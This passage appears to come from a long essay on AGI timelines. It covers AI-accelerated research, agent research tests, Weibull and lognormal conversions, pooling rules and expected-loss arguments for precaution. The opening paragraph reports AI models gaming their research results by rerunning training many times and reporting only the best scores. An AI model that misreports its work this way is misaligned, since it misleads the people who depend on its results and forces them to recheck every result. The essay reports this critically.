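Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Picking the best score can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Such behaviour makes research done by AI less valuable even when some of it is good, because a person has to check every result.

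The standard was high, since SDPO worked and most human attempts at a new method probably fail. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seemed to know the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so a lack of new ideas was not the only problem.

The other test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model's input no longer resembles the data it learned from. The model had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and further funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the human papers then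 graded its papers on a six-point scale. They gave one 2 points and the other 1, and rejected both.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The median collaborator gave a 30 percent chance that a paper would be good enough to accept.

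The agents failed at deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. They had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviews found many of the faults the human experts later named, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result.

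Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model or set of tools.

### Why both sets of findings can be true

METR estimated how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI achieves without people. A researcher who chooses the questions and leaves the coding to an AI assistant can work several times faster, even if the assistant would fail alone. The agents in the second test were close to this kind of assistant, since they did the engineering well and the planning badly.

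AECI is based on test scores, and a company can raise many of these by optimising for well-specified goals. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development is such optimisation and how much depends on open-ended research. If most of it is optimisation, today's AI could drive rapid progress for some time despite its poor judgement.

Anthropic's staff also have stronger models than the ones in these tests. That probably explains part of the difference, but it remains with newer public models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

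So AI can speed up research substantially and still be unable to take it over. If it remains unable to, the feedback loop may stall. Suppose Cotra is right that researchers are ten times as productive, so each piece of research takes them a tenth of the time it used to. If they spend all of that time on judgement that AI cannot provide, their productivity can't rise any further. Under Cotra's formulas, with compute and algorithms contributing equally, overall progress would then stay at about twice the old rate, or slow down as ideas become harder to find. The doubling could therefore be close to the peak, even if it looks like the start of an explosion.

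A lasting shortage of chips for experiments would have a similar effect. Davidson thinks METR's finding counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but not against the more moderate view that chips will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Tadepalli argues that more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, may have caused part of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to the acceleration, and sustaining it will require buying chips ever faster.

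Davidson considers accelerating progress more likely than he used to, but says it "could still go either way". He is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project, although he agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's approach to model how much judgement affects when TED-AI arrives. It separates the skill of predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which a company can check and train for, from the skill of knowing whether a better score means a better model in practice, which is much harder to check. In its projections, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the same fast rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

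Slower judgement thus delays TED-AI by 20 months in this model, but TED-AI still arrives before the end of 2029. However, the slower rate is a guess, and the model assumes that computing power keeps growing by about 180 percent a year. It also assumes that judgement improves steadily, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test kept making the same mistakes after other AI systems had pointed them out.

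## Whether the forecasts add up to 10 percent

Only a few of the groups have given a probability of AGI by the end of 2029. The table below shows their figures in plain type and, for the other groups, estimates in italics based on the dates they gave.

| Group and event | Date of forecast | Median year | 10 percent year | Chance by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | November 2026 | *2027 or later* | *2027* | *More than 35–65%* |
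| Hassabis, AGI | October 2026 | *2028–2029* | – | *About 50%* |
| Metaculus users, four tests | Mid-2026 | 2030 | *2027* | *About 40%* |
| AI safety leaders, 90% of job roles | February 2026 | 2033 | *2028* | *About 20%* |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | Spring 2026 | *2053* (2047 if it comes this century) | *2033–2034* | *1–4%* |
| LEAP experts, AGI | Spring 2026 | *2057* (2050 if it comes this century) | *2034–2035* | *1–3%* |
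| AI researchers, HLMI | Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2027 | *About 15%* |
| AI researchers, FAOL | Autumn 2023 | 2116 | 2037 | *About 5%* |
| Samotsvety, AI that passes for human | January 2023 | 2038 | *Before 2030* | 31% by 2030 |
| Tournament superforecasters, Bostrom affirms AGI | October 2022 | *2050–2100* | *About 2040* | 1% by 2030 |

Hassabis gave no probability, so we treat the years in which he expects AGI as his median. Lifland and colleagues' 35 to 65 percent covers only the period before 2028, so their probability by the end of 2029 must be higher. The estimates for Metaculus users and the safety leaders come from a simple curve through each group's 25 and 50 percent dates.

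The forecast chances range from about 1 percent to more than 50. The two highest come from people who already expected AGI soon. They are also the two most recent, which could mean that this autumn's evidence strongly favours early AGI, but neither LEAP nor AI Impacts has published new AGI dates since that evidence appeared.

### From a median of 2050 to a chance by 2029

The spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives enough detail for a rough conversion. Assuming that AGI comes this century, the experts put the chance of it arriving at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Those dates are 13, 24 and 39 years from mid-2026.

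A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the time until a part fails, can describe such a forecast:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^c)

Here F(t) is the chance that AGI arrives within t years, and λ sets how long the wait is. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, stays the same over time when c is 1 and rises when c is greater than 1. With c = 1.43 and λ = 31, the curve passes almost exactly through all three of the experts' dates.

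The end of 2029 is 3.5 years from mid-2026, and F(3.5) is 4.3 percent. The experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, so their forecasts imply a 3.4 percent chance (80 percent of 4.3 percent) of AGI by the end of 2029. That overall chance reaches 10 percent when F reaches 12.5 percent, 7.6 years out, in early 2034.

Another common choice is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It gives much less probability to the first few years. The best-fitting lognormal curve misses the experts' median by about a year, gives a 0.8 percent chance by the end of 2029, and reaches 10 percent in 2035. The Weibull curve fits better, but its better fit is weak evidence about the years before 2030, because the earliest date the experts gave is 2039.

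A simpler way to estimate the highest reasonable figure is to spread the 25 percent chance before 2039 evenly over the 13 years. That gives a 6.7 percent chance of AGI before 2030, or 5.4 percent after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't come this century. To reach 10 percent with that allowance, half of the probability before 2039 would have to fall in the first three and a half years. The median expert would have to think AGI much more likely in a typical year before 2030 than in a typical year of the 2030s. That is possible if they expect rapid progress that will either produce AGI soon or stall, but nothing in the published answers suggests it.

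By the same method, a forecast made in December 2026 with a median of early 2038 gives a 10 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029 if its curve is shaped like the LEAP experts'. If the yearly chance is constant, a median as late as 2046 gives the same result. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. Most such forecasts therefore imply roughly 10 percent or more by the end of 2029. A median in the late 2040s or later usually implies less, unless the forecaster thinks AGI will come either very soon or after a long delay.

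Converting a forecast between similar time spans can also introduce errors. *AGI x-risk timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasters should lead with the year by which they give AGI a 10 percent chance, instead of their median year. It claimed a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10 percent chance within ten years, and cited the researcher Holden Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10 percent within fourteen years. A commenter objected that this estimate didn't support the claim. The author then converted 10 percent in fourteen years to 6 or 7 percent in ten, which is about right. A constant yearly chance gives 7.3 percent, and a curve shaped like LEAP's gives 6.3 percent.

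The median and the 10 percent year can move in opposite directions. Grace and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2023, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved earlier, while their 10 percent date moved later. Someone who followed only the median would have wrongly concluded that researchers thought full automation had become more likely in the near future.

### The minority that a median hides

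The LEAP figures are medians, so they show what a typical panelist expects but not how much the others disagree. If 80 panelists give AGI a 3 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and 20 give it 40 percent, the median is 3 percent but the average is just over 10 percent. The median would still be 3 percent if those 20 had answered 90 percent.

In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the average chance researchers gave to HLMI within ten years was nearly twice the median. If the forecasts of LEAP's experts were equally skewed, their median of 3.4 percent would correspond to an average of about 6 percent. The ratio might be larger for a period as short as three and a half years, because nearly everyone outside the minority who give high chances would give a very small number.

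The minority's forecasts affect the average more than the median. That makes the average the better summary if the minority knows something about AI that the others don't, and the worse one if they are careless or like dramatic answers. LEAP supports a figure of a few percent for its typical member, but we can't tell whether the panel's average is close to 10 percent because the institute's summary doesn't give the average or the spread of the experts' near-term answers.

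### What seventy years without AGI imply

Another way to forecast AGI is to use how often long-sought technologies arrive in any given year, rather than people's opinions. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036, defining AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

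The simplest version treats each year of AI research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Let 1/v be the chance someone would have given to the first year. After k years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(v + k), which falls a little with every failure. The chance of at least one success in the next n years is:

P = n / (v − 1 + k + n)

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed since then without AGI, and three years will remain before the end of 2029. The second column of results counts only from 2000, for readers who think earlier computers were too weak for the failure to build AGI on them to provide much evidence.

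| Chance assumed for the first year | Counting from 1956 (k = 70) | Counting from 2000 (k = 26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it gives the first year of research an even chance of success, which he considers unreasonable. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI by 1966 at 91 percent. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on what would have been reasonable for other ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build. With those values, the simple version gives at most 2.3 percent by the end of 2029, even counting from 2000.

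A year of research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so Davidson's fuller version also defines an attempt as a given percentage increase in the total work of AI researchers, or in the computing power of the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so these definitions put more attempts in the coming years. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent based on calendar years, 8 percent based on researchers' work and 15 percent based on computing power.

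He then combined the three and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. His central estimate was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036. Spread evenly over the sixteen years from 2021, 8 percent is about half a percent a year, or 1.6 percent over three years. The same conversion turns 18 percent into 3.7 percent over three years. This conversion is rough because faster growth in computing power would put more attempts into the next three years.

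A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called the method useless, saying that AI research never had a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of describing AI research as a series of attempts, but Davidson argues in his report that the method doesn't need that description to be true. It depends on how much total effort someone would have expected AGI to take, and the attempts are a convenient way to express that. However, the assumed chance of success in the first year affects the answer most, and he admits that choosing it is highly subjective.

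With this method, Davidson also finds that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that probability below about 5 percent would need to have thought, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson deliberately left current AI capabilities out of his estimate. He asks the reader to imagine someone isolated since 1956 who is told only, once a year, how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. That person would not know whether the latest system could play draughts or prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their estimate is a starting point, and anyone who has seen today's AI should adjust it.

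How far to change it depends on how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were still far away. Suppose someone starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and counts from 1956. They give AGI a 1.74 percent chance by the end of 2029 and a 10.6 percent chance within 20 years. Suppose they also think AI as capable as today's would have had an 80 percent chance of existing by now if AGI is at most 20 years away, and a 10 percent chance if it is further off. Their revised chance by the end of 2029 is:

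(0.80 × 0.0174) / (0.80 × 0.106 + 0.10 × 0.894) = 8 percent

If they lower the 10 percent to 5, the result is 11 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the calculation assumes only that AI like today's would be unlikely if AGI were more than 20 years away. It doesn't assume that such AI is any more likely if AGI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2045. A sceptic who thinks language models will stall could reasonably reject the 20-year assumption. If they think today's AI is half as likely when AGI is more than 20 years away as when it is nearer, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is only about 3 percent.

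### How much weight the early forecasts need

Someone who can't decide which group is right can combine their forecasts. Suppose one camp gives AGI a 50 percent chance by the end of 2029 and another gives it between 1 and 4 percent, close to the figures for Hassabis and LEAP. There are two common ways to pool them. If the early camp's probability is A, the late camp's is B and the early camp gets a share w of the weight, the first rule is an ordinary weighted average:

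P = wA + (1 − w)B

The second averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking their geometric mean:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w ln(A / (1 − A)) + (1 − w) ln(B / (1 − B))

The table shows the share of the weight the early camp needs for the pooled forecast to be 10 percent.

| Early camp's forecast | Late camp's forecast | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 38% | 69% |
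| 25% | 4% | 29% | 47% |
| 50% | 1% | 18% | 52% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% | 31% |
| 75% | 1% | 12% | 42% |
| 75% | 4% | 8% | 23% |

Under the first rule, a reader who gives the early camp about a one-in-six chance of being right, and takes its forecast to be 50 percent, should estimate about 10 percent. Under the second, the reader would have to give the early camp between a third and a half of the weight to reach the same estimate, so the choice of rule matters about as much as the choice of whom to believe.

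*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for averaging probabilities. If one of several experts has a good model of the question and the others add nothing, but you can't tell which expert it is, each forecast should count in proportion to the chance that it comes from the good one. This gives the ordinary average. Averaging probabilities also keeps the answers to related questions consistent. For example, three experts might each divide their probability among AGI before 2030, AGI from 2030 to 2050, and AGI later or never, with each giving 50 percent to a different period and 25 percent to the other two. By symmetry, the pooled chance of each period should be a third, but averaging log-odds gives about 32.5 percent for each, so the total is about 97 percent instead of 100.

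One careless person can dominate an ordinary average of probabilities. If nine people say a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred, a million times the nine people's estimate. Averaging log-odds gives a result closer to that estimate. It also did better on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, with a mean squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities.

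Adamczewski found that, for the 2023 survey, the ordinary average gives roughly the same result as raising every answer below 10 percent to 10, lowering every answer above 90 percent to 90, and then averaging the log-odds. The ordinary average therefore hardly distinguishes between a researcher who answers 1 percent and one who answers 8 percent.

Averaging log-odds works best when forecasters see different amounts of the same evidence. One of the post's commenters simulated this by letting experts look at a developing situation at random times. Those who looked last knew the most and tended to give the most extreme forecasts, so averaging log-odds did better because it gives extreme forecasts more weight. The AGI forecasts don't follow this pattern. In log-odds, 2 percent is much more extreme than 50 percent, but the people whose answers imply about 2 percent responded in spring, while several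 of those near 50 percent had seen the autumn's results.

An extreme number may also just be a default. In the post's example, one expert gives every sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. The second expert is claiming special knowledge about the coin, although the first gave the more extreme number. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1 percent chance because dramatic change is rare is like the first expert. There is more reason to take the 1 percent at face value if the forecaster reached it by studying why models fail at long projects.

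The ordinary average seems the better rule for combining the two camps, because they mainly disagree about which account of AI progress is correct. In one account, AI takes over its own research and progress keeps accelerating. In the other, progress stalls for lack of judgement, computing power or skills that are hard to test. AGI within three years is quite likely if the first account is right and very unlikely if the second is. Averaging log-odds, or taking the median, works better within a camp, where people mostly share an account and differ over details.

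The weight in this calculation is the probability that the early camp's account is right, not the camp's share of experts. Company leaders' errors were small in Todd's comparison, which is a reason to give the early camp more than a token weight. But Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than those who expected it later. A weight of 15 percent is easy to defend on this forecasting record, but 50 percent would need more support, such as good evidence that AI's research judgement is improving as fast as its coding.

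### People who influence one another

Many of the people who expect AGI soon share sources and influences, so treating their forecasts as independent would exaggerate the evidence. The same is true of people who expect it later, since AI researchers share textbooks, conferences and memories of earlier disappointments.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of a crowd. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then N forecasters are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

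N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 59 AI safety leaders provide as much information as 4.7 independent forecasters, and the 1,714 researchers who answered about HLMI provide as much as 5.0. The larger survey's size therefore gives it almost no advantage in estimating when AGI will arrive, and weighting each group by its number of members would be a mistake. The larger survey is still better for learning what the whole field believes.

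A pooled forecast can also be too low. If two groups have independent evidence, the right combined forecast can lie outside the range of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of an event with a starting probability of 10 percent. Two experts find separate evidence, and each raises the figure to 25 percent. Someone who knows this should raise it to 50 percent, because each piece of evidence triples the odds, but either pooling rule would give only 25. For AGI the danger is small, because nearly everyone is looking at the same models and test results, but the pooled figure could still be too low.

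### Forecasts of different events

The two camps' figures also describe different events, and correcting for this changes both. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only when it is on sale and most of the panel agrees that it exists. If a system takes a year to meet these requirements after it is first built, the experts' probability that one exists somewhere by the end of 2029 equals their probability that the requirements are met by the end of 2030. On the Weibull curve, that is 4.9 percent instead of 3.4 percent. If it takes two years, the probability is 6.4 percent.

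The early camp's figure should come down, because the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the forecast from 50 percent to 20, the overall forecast is 44 percent. Without any corrections, the ordinary average reaches 10 percent when the early camp gets 14 percent of the weight. With this correction and a one-year correction to LEAP, it reaches 10 percent when the early camp gets 13 percent. The two corrections nearly cancel, although that depends on the sizes assumed here.

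The pooled estimate should use the AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI rather than its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the latter only has to be good at AI research. The surveyed researchers' 15 percent for HLMI is, if anything, too low for AGI, because HLMI is harder to reach.

### Surveys from before the autumn

No one who answered the LEAP or AI Impacts surveys had seen METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, or the mathematical proofs of November. On 19 November Croxton reported that experts were moving their dates earlier, under a headline that quoted one saying "I was seriously wrong". The report is good evidence that some experts changed their minds, but a journalist looking for such experts will not usually interview those who haven't.

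Recent forecasts tend to be better. On the same 847 Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the error of the ordinary average from 0.138 to 0.122, a bigger improvement than changing the pooling rule. Most of those questions were about nearer-term events that a week's news can settle, so the benefit is probably smaller for AGI.

If the autumn's evidence meant that everything LEAP's experts expected would happen faster by the same factor, starting in mid-2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 would reach 10 percent at 2.2 times the speed on the Weibull curve and at nearly 2.6 times on the lognormal curve. At twice the speed, the Weibull curve gives 8.9 percent. Both factors are far below the factor of nearly seven needed to bring the median forward to the end of 2029.

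METR's estimate of about 2 is close to the required factor, but it describes one company and compares its pace with the past. The panelists may already have expected some acceleration, in which case their forecasts already include part of the doubling. Others would doubt that faster progress on well-specified tasks brings AGI closer at the same rate. If the true pace was 1.5 times what the experts expected, their chance of AGI by the end of 2029 would be about 6 percent.

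The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests how forecasters might react to stronger evidence. AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a dramatic acceleration of AI progress in the coming decade, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 percent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That increase multiplies the odds by 2.5, and the same multiplication would raise LEAP's 3.4 percent to about 8 percent. But AI hasn't met that condition, since METR's longest time horizons are about 27 hours and the agents that tried open-ended research in 2026 did badly.

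Panelists have also changed their views slowly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely importance twice, nine months apart, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-point scale, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. Panelists would probably give earlier dates for AGI in a new survey, but the group would have to shift more than it has before for its median member to give AGI a 10 percent chance by the end of 2029.

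### Whether 10 percent just means "unsure"

A sceptic might say that 10 percent is what people answer when they have no idea but don't want to rule something out. The 2023 survey provides some evidence for this. The median answer was 10 percent both for HLMI within ten years and for the full automation of labour within fifty. Researchers who had thought carefully about both questions would probably not have given the same chance to two nearly identical events over such different periods. AI Impacts also mentioned the figure to half of its respondents, by asking them for the year when the chance would reach 10 percent.

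The objection is weaker against a forecast that someone has built up from parts. Being unsure about AGI doesn't by itself lead to 10 percent. Someone who knew nothing about present AI, and used Davidson's method with calendar years from 1956, would say between 0.3 and 4 percent. Getting from 4 percent to 10 requires today's AI to be about 2.6 times as likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2029 as if it isn't. Starting from 0.8 percent, it has to be about 14 times as likely. A 10 percent forecast therefore depends on a claim about what AI's recent progress means, which others can dispute.

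If the yearly chance of AGI stays constant, 10 percent over three years means about 3.5 percent a year, a 27 percent chance by the end of 2035 and an even chance by 2046. Someone who accepts the 10 percent but thinks the later figures are too high needs to explain why the yearly chance would fall. They might, for example, expect computing power to grow more slowly after 2030, when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly.

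The 10 percent figure is still imprecise. Changing the curve lowers LEAP's estimate from 3.4 percent to 0.8 percent, and changing the pooling rule can more than double the weight the early camp needs. Nobody can tell a 7 percent chance from a 12 percent chance with evidence this rough. The difference between 1 percent and 10 percent is easier to argue about because it reflects a disagreement over whether AI's research judgement will catch up with its coding before 2030. Asking forecasters who say 10 percent for their chance by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2040 is a simple check on what they mean. If they answer 10 percent both times, they were only saying that they were unsure.

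## Whether a small near-term probability calls for action now

People who dismiss the danger of AGI arriving soon may mean that the chance is practically zero, or that society should ignore the chance even though it isn't zero. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, finds it hard to tell which they mean and considers both positions unreasonable. He argues in four steps that even a 1 percent chance calls for preparation:

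1. Humanity will build superintelligence at some point, since nothing in principle prevents it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could slowly lose control over their own future.
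4. Society shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of this kind, and a 1 percent chance within ten years of building something humanity might not survive is credible enough.

Chappell concludes that AI calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

Superintelligence is harder to build than AGI, but 1 percent is still a modest estimate. The dates that LEAP's experts gave in spring 2026 imply roughly a 2 to 5 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, depending on the shape of the probability curve. If superintelligence followed by then in half of those cases, its chance would be 1 to 2.5 percent. Chappell claims only that nobody is entitled to be sure superintelligence wouldn't cause a disaster, not that it probably would. Rejecting that claim, as LeCun presumably would, requires confidence about how a machine that nobody has built would behave.

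80,000 Hours makes a similar point with an aeroplane. If 30 percent of experts say that a plane will explode and 70 percent say it won't, a passenger shouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. Even if the 30 percent had only a one in ten chance of being right, that would be too great a risk to take to catch a flight.

The plane comparison understates the downsides of caution. A passenger can usually take the next plane, but slowing AI would delay its benefits, and other countries might not slow down. The experts in the comparison also disagree about a disaster, whereas AI forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, and it could arrive by the end of 2029 and do no great harm.

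### The 10 percent year as a deadline

In 2022 *AGI x-risk timelines* proposed that people treat the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, instead of the median year, as the deadline for making it safe. *AI Risk timelines* (January 2026) repeated the proposal and called for a global treaty banning superintelligence by that deadline. Both essays adapt an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw a 10 percent chance that an alien spacecraft would soon land, governments would do far more than they now do about AI.

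The choice of 10 percent looks arbitrary, but a standard result from inventory planning shows what would justify it. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs e, and each year of being unready after AGI arrives costs l. The expected cost is lowest if preparations finish in the year T for which:

P(AGI by T) = e / (e + l)

If being ready a year late is as bad as being ready a year early, the right deadline for preparation is the median forecast year for AGI. If being late is nine times as bad, the deadline is the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and if it is 99 times as bad, the year by which the chance is 1 percent. For cheap measures, such as protecting AI models from theft, a ratio of nine seems low, since a disaster may be irreversible. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would be expensive every year it lasted, so its ratio is smaller and its deadline later. It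 therefore makes little sense to set one deadline for every kind of preparation.

Planners given a deadline may also think they can stop preparing once it has passed. *AI Risk timelines* took 2026 as the 10 percent year, based on an average of several forecasting platforms, and 2026 is nearly over without a generally accepted AGI. This doesn't refute the forecast, because nine out of ten such dates should pass without AGI. If the yearly chance stays at about 3.5 percent, the 10 percent year is always three years away, so planners have to stay prepared indefinitely.

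### The expected loss and what an action can change

The usual way to weigh a small chance of a disaster is to multiply the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 (P), the chance of disaster if it arrives (D) and the number of people who would die (N):

Expected deaths = P × D × N

For D, people often use AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is an imperfect fit because the question didn't tell respondents to assume that AGI arrives, let alone by 2029, and because people could survive disempowerment. *AGI x-risk timelines* cites a survey of people working on AI risk, whose median estimate was 30 percent, and argues that the figure should be higher for early AGI because there would be less time to make it safe. But people who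 choose to work on AI risk are likely to consider it large.

The table uses 5 percent and a world population of 8.3 billion. Its last two columns show how much of the risk a measure would have to remove to be worth its cost, if society will pay $1 million to prevent one death. The first of these columns is for a $10 billion programme of research and inspection, and the second is for a slowdown that costs the world $5 trillion in lost output.

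| Chance of AGI by end of 2029 | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Share of risk the programme must remove | Share of risk the slowdown must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 41.5 million | 0.024% | 12% |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.15 million | 0.24% | More than 100% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 200,000 | 41,500 | 24% | More than 100% |

A one-in-2,000 chance over three years is about the average person's risk of dying on the road, since traffic kills roughly 1.2 million people a year. Governments spend heavily on road safety, so a 1 percent chance of AGI is enough to justify some spending.

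A large expected loss is a reason to act only if an action would reduce it, and arguments from high stakes often omit this condition. A measure that removes a share r of the risk prevents r × P × D × N expected deaths. The share could be negative, for example if a careful company's delay let a careless one build AGI first.

Whether the chance is 1 or 10 percent matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. The cheap programme is easy to justify at both probabilities, because it needs to remove only a tiny part of the risk to be worth its cost. The slowdown could be worthwhile at 10 percent, but at 1 percent it would cost too much even if it removed the danger completely. The table leaves out future generations and any protection against AGI that arrives after 2029, and including either would strengthen the case for the slowdown.

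It also leaves out the lives that AGI might save. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would quickly prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. A 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone amounts to 415 million expected deaths, so the delay would save lives overall if it removed more than 1.4 percent of that risk. The chance that AGI comes early doesn't affect this comparison, because the delay would cause or prevent deaths only if AGI does come early.

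### Where the 1 percent comes from

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written at length on the risk of human extinction, criticises the practice of giving a startling claim a small but respectable probability and then using the high stakes to justify action. He thinks claims that seem implausible at the outset need extensive argument before they deserve even a 1 percent probability.

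An AI researcher who commented on Chappell's essay objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any one of them starts far below 1 percent. The researcher thought that progress in language models shouldn't raise that chance, because these models can't recognise which abilities they lack and set out to learn them. Early progress can also make a technology seem closer than it is. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating the powers of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, and the first general-purpose electronic computer came about a century later.

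Chappell replied that the present decade is not typical. Superintelligence is much more likely to come soon after a burst of surprising progress than at a random time, and the present period surely ranks among the fifty greatest in the history of computer science. Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have been 99 percent sure of a long wait, still leaving a 1 percent chance of a short one. Another commenter started from a 25 percent chance within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5 percent per decade, and divided by five to allow for the sceptics' arguments. The commenter considered the resulting 0.5 percent still high enough to worry about.

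These replies show that 1 percent is a reasonable guess, but they don't measure anything. The expert surveys provide better support, because LEAP's panel includes many people with no particular reason to expect AGI soon. A sceptic who defends a figure far below 1 percent has to explain why both the company leaders and the typical expert on that panel are wrong.

Some people respond that the future of AI is too uncertain to put a number on. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander calls one form of this a fallacy: reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. It would be equally wrong to conclude from ignorance alone that AI is dangerous.

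Another critic of Chappell's essay compared belief in early AGI with religious belief. Hinduism has about 1.2 billion followers, including many more scientists and professors than expect AGI soon, and the stakes would be enormous if its account of the soul were true. The critic asked why, if high stakes and clever believers are enough, we shouldn't give Hinduism more than a 1 percent chance of being true and act accordingly. This is a good reply to anyone whose only evidence is that intelligent people are worried. But AGI would not break any known law of nature, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it and have produced results that outsiders can check. Religions also recommend incompatible actions, so the stakes of one partly offset those of another. There is a similar but smaller offset with AI, where a slowdown could make the world either safer or more dangerous.

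### Pascal's mugger

Philosophers have studied how arguments based on high stakes go wrong when the probability is tiny. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

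Bradley Monton, in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019), argues that people may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, and puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

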